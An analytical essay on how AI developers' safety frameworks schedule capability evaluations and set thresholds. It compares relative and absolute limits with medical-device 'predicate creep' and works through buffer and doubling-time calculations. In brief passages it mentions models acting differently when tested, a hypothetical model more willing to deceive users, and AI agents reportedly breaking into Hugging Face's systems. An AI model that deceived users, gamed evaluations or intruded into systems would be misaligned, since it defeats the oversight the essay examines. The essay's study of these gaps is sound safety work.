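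The FDA had little power to reject a bad reference device, or predicate. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said the law required the centre to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). A manufacturer's voluntary recall did not disqualify it.

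Surgical meshes have a similar history. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found 400 earlier devices among their predicates. Almost all of these devices descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. About 16% of the recent meshes had an ancestor that had since been recalled for serious flaws in its design or materials. The FDA had cleared these newer meshes partly on the basis of a comparison with flawed devices, though this doesn't prove that they had the same flaws. Each recalled mesh had been on sale for three to five years, and had served as a reference for others, before its faults came to light.

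Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" to mean gradual change through repeated clearances. They say that laboratory testing effectively controls the risk in most cases when the changes are small, but that there is often little public evidence of what testing was done.

Congress later wrote a fixed baseline into one part of the law. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to make planned changes to a device without a new application if the FDA has approved the plan, much as the agency had proposed for AI devices in 2019. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* allows only the version from before those changes to serve as a predicate, the reference for another device. An updated version therefore can't become a predicate just by passing the manufacturer's own checks.

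### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The hip implant is an imperfect example of small, permitted losses adding up, because its earliest predecessors were already poor and the FDA's decision relied on similarity of design instead of measured results in patients. AI developers usually test how a new version behaves before accepting it. A developer who retrained a model 95 times and ran a good refusal test after each change would have much better evidence than DePuy had.

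AI developers can also keep exact copies of old versions, run them on the same prompts as a candidate, and restore one if an update goes wrong. A surgeon can't easily replace an implant already inside a patient. These differences make a fixed baseline much more practical for AI than for medicine, so developers have less excuse for comparing a candidate only with its predecessor.

In other respects AI developers are worse off. Hip registries record whether very large numbers of patients needed another operation, which is a clear outcome. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the harm that follows when a model answers a request it should have refused. Models also change much faster than hip implants, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

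There are similar reasons for some caution about Feng and colleagues' results. Their software had two measures with known correct answers, and their rules involved testing each update on new data. A general-purpose model has many more properties to check, including some that no one has thought to measure.

The problem of split predicates does carry over. Suppose version A refuses 98% of harmful requests and exceeds its instructions on 5% of tasks, while version B refuses 94% and exceeds its instructions on 2%. A candidate that refuses 94% and exceeds its instructions on 5% matches B on refusals and A on following instructions, but it has the worse of their two results on each measure. A gate avoids this if it requires the candidate to pass on every measure against the same reference model.

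The mesh study also suggests that a developer who discovers a serious fault in an old version should recheck any later version that passed by comparison with it. The later version could still have the fault if the test missed it in the old one.

### What an absolute limit needs

An absolute limit can hold a model's score above the same floor whether there are 25 iterations or 2,500. It can also catch a fault shared by the current version and the candidate, which a relative criterion would miss. An absolute limit works only if the developer can specify the right level, the test keeps measuring the property that matters, and the developer doesn't move the limit as models approach it.

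Choosing a level is difficult for rare but serious failures. A developer might decide that a model must not help with a certain kind of dangerous request more than once in 10,000 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need to run about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure. For other properties, such as how readily a model should defer to a user's wishes, there may be no agreed level at all. Testing whether the candidate is worse than an earlier version is easier, and is a reasonable way to detect small changes in a model already well above any minimum.

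A relative criterion doesn't settle what is acceptable. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that testing a treatment against a standard assumes there is already good evidence for the standard. Comparing a new model with a reference model likewise assumes that someone has judged the reference safe enough, and later comparisons can't be more reassuring than that judgement.

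A well-defined limit can still fail if it relies on the wrong measurement. Doctors had a threshold of 7 parts per billion for metal in the blood of patients with metal-on-metal hips. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, some patients above the threshold had no symptoms, and some below it had been harmed. The failed hips had also worn down more than the manufacturers' laboratory tests predicted. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by checking a model's score against a limit without tools, then releasing the model with a harness that makes it far more capable and pushes it past the limit.

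Replacing a weak test is also simpler under a relative criterion, because the developer can write new prompts and run both model versions on them. With an absolute limit, the developer also has to choose a new level, since a refusal rate of 95% on the old prompts might correspond to 90% on harder ones. The developer could then make the limit more lenient, intentionally or not.

A limit can drift through repeated revisions, just as a reference model can. If a developer raises a capability limit by 5% each time a model gets close to it, 14 increases will nearly double it. Exceptions can also keep an absolute standard from being fully applied for decades. In 1976 Congress intended high-risk devices such as metal-on-metal hips to go through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. But it temporarily allowed them to use the 510(k) route instead.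 In 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending the exception. The stricter requirement took effect for metal-on-metal total hips only in May 2016. The FDA now lists no approved metal-on-metal total hips.

Even an absolute limit should be open to revision. The FDA came to doubt the blood-metal threshold because of studies of patients, which are a legitimate reason to reconsider it. A developer has a much weaker case for moving a limit if it finds a reason only after a candidate has failed. It would then be adjusting the standard to fit the model, which would make the limit another moving reference.

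## Evaluation intervals and triggers in the developers' safety frameworks

A capability threshold has no effect until someone measures a model against it, so the developers' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will handle severe risks, must also specify when a full evaluation is due. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timing among the elements the early frameworks shared. The typical times it gives are before deployment, during training and after deployment.

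A developer can tie the next evaluation to the calendar, to an event such as a release, or to growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms, a rough measure of model progress). It can also rely on its own judgement that a model has changed enough to need re-evaluation. Outsiders can check a calendar deadline much more easily than a judgement. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from fixed multiples of compute and now rely on six-month cycles and judgement.

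### Anthropic's intervals and its lost buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for a full evaluation whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or three months had passed. It also set a safety buffer, a margin between a model's measured capability and a capability threshold that covers growth before the next full evaluation. The buffer was 6x, so the tests had to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. With evaluations every 4x, this left a further factor of 1.5 in case an evaluation came late or a model improved faster than expected.

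Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the 4x trigger but doubled the time interval to six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Anthropic made the change because the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

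On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short in the first year. Its latest evaluations at that point finished three days late. Some left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

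The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak prompting does support Anthropic's case for testing less often. If an evaluation misses an ability because nobody prompted the model properly, running it four times a year instead of twice will mostly repeat the mistake. A large new training run would still have reached the 4x trigger, so the longer interval was a drawback mainly for models that Anthropic improved by fine-tuning or with a better harness. Repeated retraining usually relies on these kinds of improvement.

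The argument for dropping the fixed 6x buffer is weaker. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model, because it didn't think the science of evaluation was mature enough to set the buffer's size. It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and thought it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Sudden changes make a buffer more necessary but also harder to calculate. Without a stated number, people outside the company can't tell whether its safety margin is shrinking.

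The same revision relaxed two other fixed requirements. Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint prompted only more evaluation and faster preparation, not the stronger safeguards that the old threshold would have required. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, didn't call for those safeguards. It may well have been right, but an absolute limit still moved as models approached it.

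### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the compute trigger with a schedule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, independent of model releases. Each report covers the capabilities and behaviour of Anthropic's models, the ways they could cause catastrophic harm and the safeguards in place. Each new model still gets a system card, but Anthropic intends the Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for longer, for several months.

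A Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

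Under these rules, a model can be in use for more than six months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic publishes one report 30 days after its coverage date and the next six months later, a model it started using the day after the first coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months. The second report must consider whether past decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable.

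Off-cycle updates are meant to cover the interval. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed.
- It determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

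The 30 days start from the determination, so a slow determination also delays the deadline. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. The review could find a missed deadline, but it doesn't assess the substance of decisions, so it couldn't overrule a judgement that a new model was not "significantly" more capable.

The August report shows why the off-cycle rule matters. METR's review of the report applied as of 15 July, and at least two models finished training after that date. If Anthropic used the full six months, its next regular report would be due in February 2027. Until then, the public would see an analysis of an unreleased model only if Anthropic determined that the model was significantly riskier or chose to publish one.

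### OpenAI's compute trigger and its replacements

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, spaced evaluations more closely than Anthropic's 4x rule. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a commitment to evaluate dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out those capabilities, then test versions with and without its safety measures. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, this rule would require six evaluations, compared with three under Anthropic's.

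*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's closer spacing of evaluations, if OpenAI could stick to it. It cited in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that a model's risks could therefore conceivably change over a 3x increase or less, which Anthropic's evaluations, spaced 4x apart, might miss. At that spacing, at least one evaluation would still have fallen while in-context learning was emerging. A change over 3x could start and finish between two evaluations, but the example doesn't show that dangerous abilities emerge that quickly.

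In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework around two levels of capability. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with such a capability (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

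The revision also changed how OpenAI tests its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, developers were increasingly updating models without fully retraining them, and OpenAI wanted assessments that could keep up with these updates. It planned to use automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. The revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance".

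OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the automated tests measure proxies, which are easier tasks whose results indicate whether a model might have reached a new tier of risk. Good enough evidence from some of these tests can rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also uses human experts who attack the model and expensive outside evaluations before it decides. Because the automated tests are cheap to run, OpenAI can examine far more versions than it would with a compute trigger. The danger is that a model improves in a way the proxies don't measure, so nothing prompts a closer look.

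OpenAI published this second framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, mainly in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's risk report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better harnesses and prompting may reveal more.

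OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It can decide against an update in three situations: if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's rules. Between full assessments it "may" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't commit to running them on every update.

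*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The existing thresholds remained in use. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 revision as the framework it was applying.

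OpenAI has since described new triggers that depend on events in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was then still developing a framework to codify this practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users.

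A review at each change of stage suits a new model, because it comes just before more people and systems are exposed to the model. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that OpenAI has already deployed and keeps retraining. Each retrained version gets both reviews if it starts again in research, but if OpenAI treats a small update as the same model, the update never changes stage and the rule doesn't require a review.

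### Google DeepMind, the EU Code and state law

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests that would leave an adequate buffer before a model reached a dangerous level, but didn't specify the buffer's size. The tests have alert thresholds set below the level of concern. When a model reaches one, company bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage from the framework in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*. An alert threshold provides a buffer only if it is low enough that a model can't go from below it to the dangerous level between two tests. Judging this requires knowing both the testing interval and the distance between the threshold and the dangerous level.

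The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's six-month decision and its exemptions follow the Code's rules on updating reports. To treat a model as similarly safe under the Code, a developer has to compare it with a "safe reference model", which must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the EU published the Code in July 2025. The new model's scores on relevant light tests must indicate no more danger than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not know of differences that would increase the risk.

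The condition on the reference model blocks the sort of chain that led to the DePuy hip implant. If model B passes as similarly safe to model A, B has not completed the full assessment, so the developer has to compare model C with A or another fully assessed model, not with B. The exception for older models is a weakness, because the Code accepts them as references without the full assessment as long as the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

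State law in the US emphasizes retesting models less. OpenAI promises to review its governance framework at least every 12 months under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code, but this review doesn't require new tests of a model. The California law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Developers decide when to make the assessments.

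The table compares the main triggers. A full evaluation or risk analysis can also follow from a developer's general promise to test before release.

| Framework | What makes an evaluation or analysis due | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 4x effective compute, or time | Three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | 4x effective compute, or time | Six months of post-training improvements |
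| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular Risk Reports, plus updates for significantly more capable or riskier models | Six months between Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | 2x effective compute | None in time |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Automated tests, with in-depth reviews | No fixed figure |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Grounds to doubt the last assessment, plus a regular decision on updating | Six months to a decision, which may be against an update |
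| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | 6x effective compute, or time | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

### Triggers that compare a model with earlier ones

Most of these triggers are relative, meaning they depend on how much a model differs from an earlier one. Whether they can miss slow change depends mainly on when developers switch to a newer model for the comparison.

A compute trigger measures growth since the last full evaluation, so small increases add up until another is due. If each iteration increases effective compute by 30%, the total is about 3.7x the starting level after five iterations and 4.8x after six, so the sixth sets off a 4x trigger. An improvement that adds little effective compute, such as a better harness, can raise capability without setting off the trigger, so the early frameworks also needed a time limit.

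Anthropic's off-cycle trigger also gives some protection against change that accumulates in small steps, because a new model is compared only with models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. Suppose a gain of 10 points on some measure of capability counts as significant, and the last analysed model scored 100. Later versions score 104, 108 and 112. If Anthropic has not published a risk analysis of the first two, the third is 12 points above the last analysed model and an analysis is due.

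If Anthropic has published a risk analysis of each version, however, the third is only 4 points above the second and triggers nothing. Anthropic has then at least examined every step, so the quality of those analyses matters most. An analysis in a system card makes a model the new reference just as one in a Risk Report does, and the policy sets no minimum depth for either. A series of brief analyses could therefore keep each new model close to its reference while the total change grew large. The next regular Risk Report would have to address that change, so it would go unexamined for months at most, provided that the report assesses the total and not only what is new.

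Comparing a new version with every earlier one made the rule strict in Feng and colleagues' simulations, but it makes Anthropic's trigger more lenient. A model must be significantly more capable than the most capable one already analysed to trigger an off-cycle analysis. This may be reasonable, since the company has less to learn from a model weaker than one it has already studied. But a model that combines one predecessor's skill in biology with another's skill at long autonomous tasks could be more dangerous than either without clearly exceeding the best earlier result on any single test.

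OpenAI does not have to update its report if the model's capabilities have not changed materially since the last update. If it decides against an update in June, its December decision should still compare the model with the older report, so two small gains would count together. They would not if staff compared each version only with the one they saw at the previous six-month decision. The exemption also depends on what counts as a "material" change, which OpenAI leaves to its own judgement.

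Value drift can more easily go unexamined, because several triggers refer only to capability. A released Claude model that was no more capable than its predecessor but more willing to deceive users wouldn't meet the condition for an off-cycle analysis, although an analysis required for another reason would have to consider the model's propensities. Anthropic's trigger for internal models is better here because it refers to risk. At OpenAI, a model whose capabilities hadn't changed would qualify for an exemption from the six-month update even if its behaviour had worsened. The company's general duty to update a report when its basis no longer holds could still apply, but only if someone had noticed the change.

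### Allowances for what competitors do

Some clauses tie a developer's obligations to the conduct of other companies. Before 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its framework dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

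Anthropic replaced it with commitments that apply in particular circumstances and concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment to delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying development or deployment.

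The first two commitments do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case, but it does not promise a delay. If a competitor catches up a little each month, Anthropic eventually loses its lead, and the commitment that depends on that lead no longer applies, even though the risks from Anthropic's own models have not changed.

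Anthropic's policy requires some openness about using the allowance. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high and relies on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, it must publish the comparison and explain how it affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must all give approval. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose as much. These rules don't cap the total risk, but they make a long series of small concessions easier to see.

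OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. How much this condition limits OpenAI depends on the baseline for measuring overall risk. Suppose one company weakens a safeguard, a second weakens its own to match, and the first then cites the second as a reason to go slightly further. If each uses the existing risk as its baseline, both can claim to have added almost none, and the standard keeps falling. Measuring risk from a fixed date or keeping an absolute minimum standard would stop the decline.

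In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed common rules that would reduce the pressure behind such allowances. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that every leading developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. The first requirement would be that people can adequately monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also wants a limit on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent of an IQ score.

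That limit would also be relative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. If people's capabilities grow mostly because they use better AI, each generation of models could help raise the limit for the next. The proposal needs a way to distinguish people's own abilities from the help they get from their tools.

### A threshold for the rate of progress

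Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is relative in another way, because it depends partly on how fast capabilities are improving. The threshold is met either at a fixed level of ability, when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five), or when there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

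The acceleration counts if Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

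Doubling here means making two years' baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be a much smaller change.

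Anthropic's baseline protects against slow change because it excludes the years in which AI contributed significantly, so earlier increases don't become part of it. If AI speeds up progress by 20% a year, the rate is 1.73 times the baseline after three years and 2.07 times after four, which crosses the doubling threshold. If Anthropic instead compared each year with the last, the increase would always be 20% and would never reach the threshold.

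Some changes could still escape the threshold for the rate of progress. For example, progress could settle at 1.9 times the baseline, just below the threshold, and five years would then bring nine and a half years' worth of progress. In that case, only the first route or the separate thresholds for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could be triggered by how capable the models had become.

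AI could also do a growing share of the work while the overall rate of progress stayed the same. If progress from other sources fell by half and AI made up the difference, AI would be responsible for half of all progress with no acceleration to measure. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that a constant or slowing rate doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well continue as it is. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it leaves out a situation that matters to a safety team, in which people have handed most of the research to models but progress looks normal.

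Third, Anthropic may date the baseline too late. Someone has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and any months of AI-assisted progress included in the baseline make a doubling harder to reach. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. If AI tools were already contributing significantly by the end of that period, the acceleration over Anthropic's baseline would be greater than 1.9-fold.

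The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who could test only released models would therefore have seen less acceleration. METR's confidence interval includes 2, so the measurement alone isn't enough to tell whether the rate has doubled. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

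The second condition, that automation is a plausible cause, is easier to meet on METR's evidence. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

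Zinner reports that before 10 November, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its filing that day said that it had met the threshold. The policy's words "observe or expect" allowed the company to rely on its expectations for future models. This is useful when measurements lag, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for an estimate whose whole range lies above 2.

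The determination has less certain consequences for any particular model. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the overall risk. By Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.2 is not such a model. The commitment to delay while in the lead also applies if Anthropic will "imminently develop" a highly capable model. But it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training.

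## How far capability can grow between two full evaluations

A six-month evaluation cycle protects a developer only if a model can't reach a capability threshold within six months of its last evaluation. That depends on how fast its capability grows and how far below the threshold it was at that evaluation.

### Growth and the safety buffer

If capability on some scale doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months.

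The safety buffer B is the threshold divided by the capability measured at the last full evaluation. If the threshold is 60 and the model scored 10, B is 6. The model stays below the threshold for the whole interval only if B is greater than 2^(T/d).

This assumes that the evaluators measured everything the model could do. They may have missed some of it because they used weak prompts, too few tools or too little computing power. If e is the model's real capability divided by its measured capability, the condition becomes:

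B > e × 2^(T/d)

The longest safe interval is therefore d × log₂(B/e). With a buffer (B) of 6 and a doubling time (d) of 89 days, the interval is 230 days if the evaluation missed nothing (e = 1). If the evaluation drew out only half of the model's capability (e = 2), the interval falls to 141 days. Each doubling of e shortens the interval by one doubling time.

The interval also includes testing time, because the developer can't act on the next evaluation until it has the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of the kind described below typically takes at least one to two weeks.

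### Measured doubling times

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR (2026) estimated in its January update that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, analysed METR's data at an 80% success rate and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

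The table shows how much a time horizon would grow at each of these rates. Under Anthropic's rules, seven months is roughly the longest a model could be in use before a Risk Report covers it.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0x | 4.1x | 5.2x |
| Four months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| 196 days | 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.1x |

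A buffer of 3x would last six months at the two slower rates but not at the fastest.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR's previous, smaller set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 for mostly the same models, which means growth of 3.2x over six months instead of 4.1x. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons more than earlier models', so the corrected doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days.

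The starting point is also uncertain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. If the true figure was at the top of that range, the model had already used up a factor of 2.3 of any buffer calculated from the central estimate, so a cautious developer would calculate the buffer from the upper end.

If progress becomes twice as fast, the doubling time halves and the growth factor over a given period is squared. Over six months, growth of 1.9x becomes 3.6x, 2.8x becomes 8x and 4.1x becomes about 17x. A developer that kept the same buffer would have to evaluate twice as often. This is a practical concern because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. However, The Indian Express notes that the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of a general capability index, not from time horizons.

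### Why a time horizon is only a stand-in for danger

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. They are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike much real work, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different time horizons. A developer therefore has some justification for applying METR's growth rate to another field, but not its time horizons.

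The developers also don't define their thresholds in hours. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Someone has to judge what task length this corresponds to before a buffer can be interpreted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

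The danger a model poses doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its time horizon. If the hardest step in an attack takes an expert 20 hours, a model whose time horizon grows from 5 hours to 10 may be little more useful to an attacker, while one that goes from 15 to 30 could complete the attack.

A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked might accept a low success rate and try repeatedly. But retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. On tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third, so retrying could change the result only on the rest.

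### Gains that a compute trigger misses

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, it takes about 230 days to reach a 4x trigger. A time horizon that doubled every 89 days would grow sixfold over the same period. A developer using a compute trigger therefore needs to know how much capability grows with compute, and that relationship can change.

Some capability gains require no training. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on cyberattack tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, its time horizon was 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimated that the time horizon for these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the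 gain from the extra tokens equals about ten months of progress.

If a full evaluation had used the smaller budget, e would be at least 3.4. At an 89-day doubling time, a buffer of 6 would then last at most 73 days instead of 230.

AISI limits each task in its main cyber test to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. In longer simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so a constant limit may also understate how fast capability is growing.

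A better harness can have a similar effect. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is not a dangerous ability, but the gap between the scores shows how much an evaluation can miss by using the wrong harness.

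Other software changes make little difference. When METR moved its tests to a new system, o3's time horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and three models scored almost the same under both systems on the new tasks. A developer can't assume a standard value for e, so it has to keep trying better tools and larger budgets on the same model.

Further training can also increase capability without a new release. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A compute trigger would prompt a new evaluation in such a case only if the additional training was large compared with all the training before it, and AISI doesn't report how large it was.

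### Sudden jumps

The growth formula assumes steady progress. If one iteration also causes a jump that multiplies capability by J, the condition becomes B > e × J × 2^(T/d). Suppose the buffer B is 6, the doubling time d is four months, and the evaluation missed nothing (e = 1). Steady growth then leaves room for a jump of about 2.1x if full evaluations are six months apart, or 3.6x if they are three months apart. Even with daily evaluations, a jump of more than 6x would take the model past the threshold in one step, though the developer would find out sooner.

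A small improvement in a model's underlying skill can greatly increase what it can accomplish. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If a model succeeded at each step independently 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. That rate would rise to about 19% with 95% success per step, and to about 52% with 98%. Steady progress on each step would look like a sudden change to anyone who recorded only completed attacks, and the change would matter because completed attacks cause the harm.

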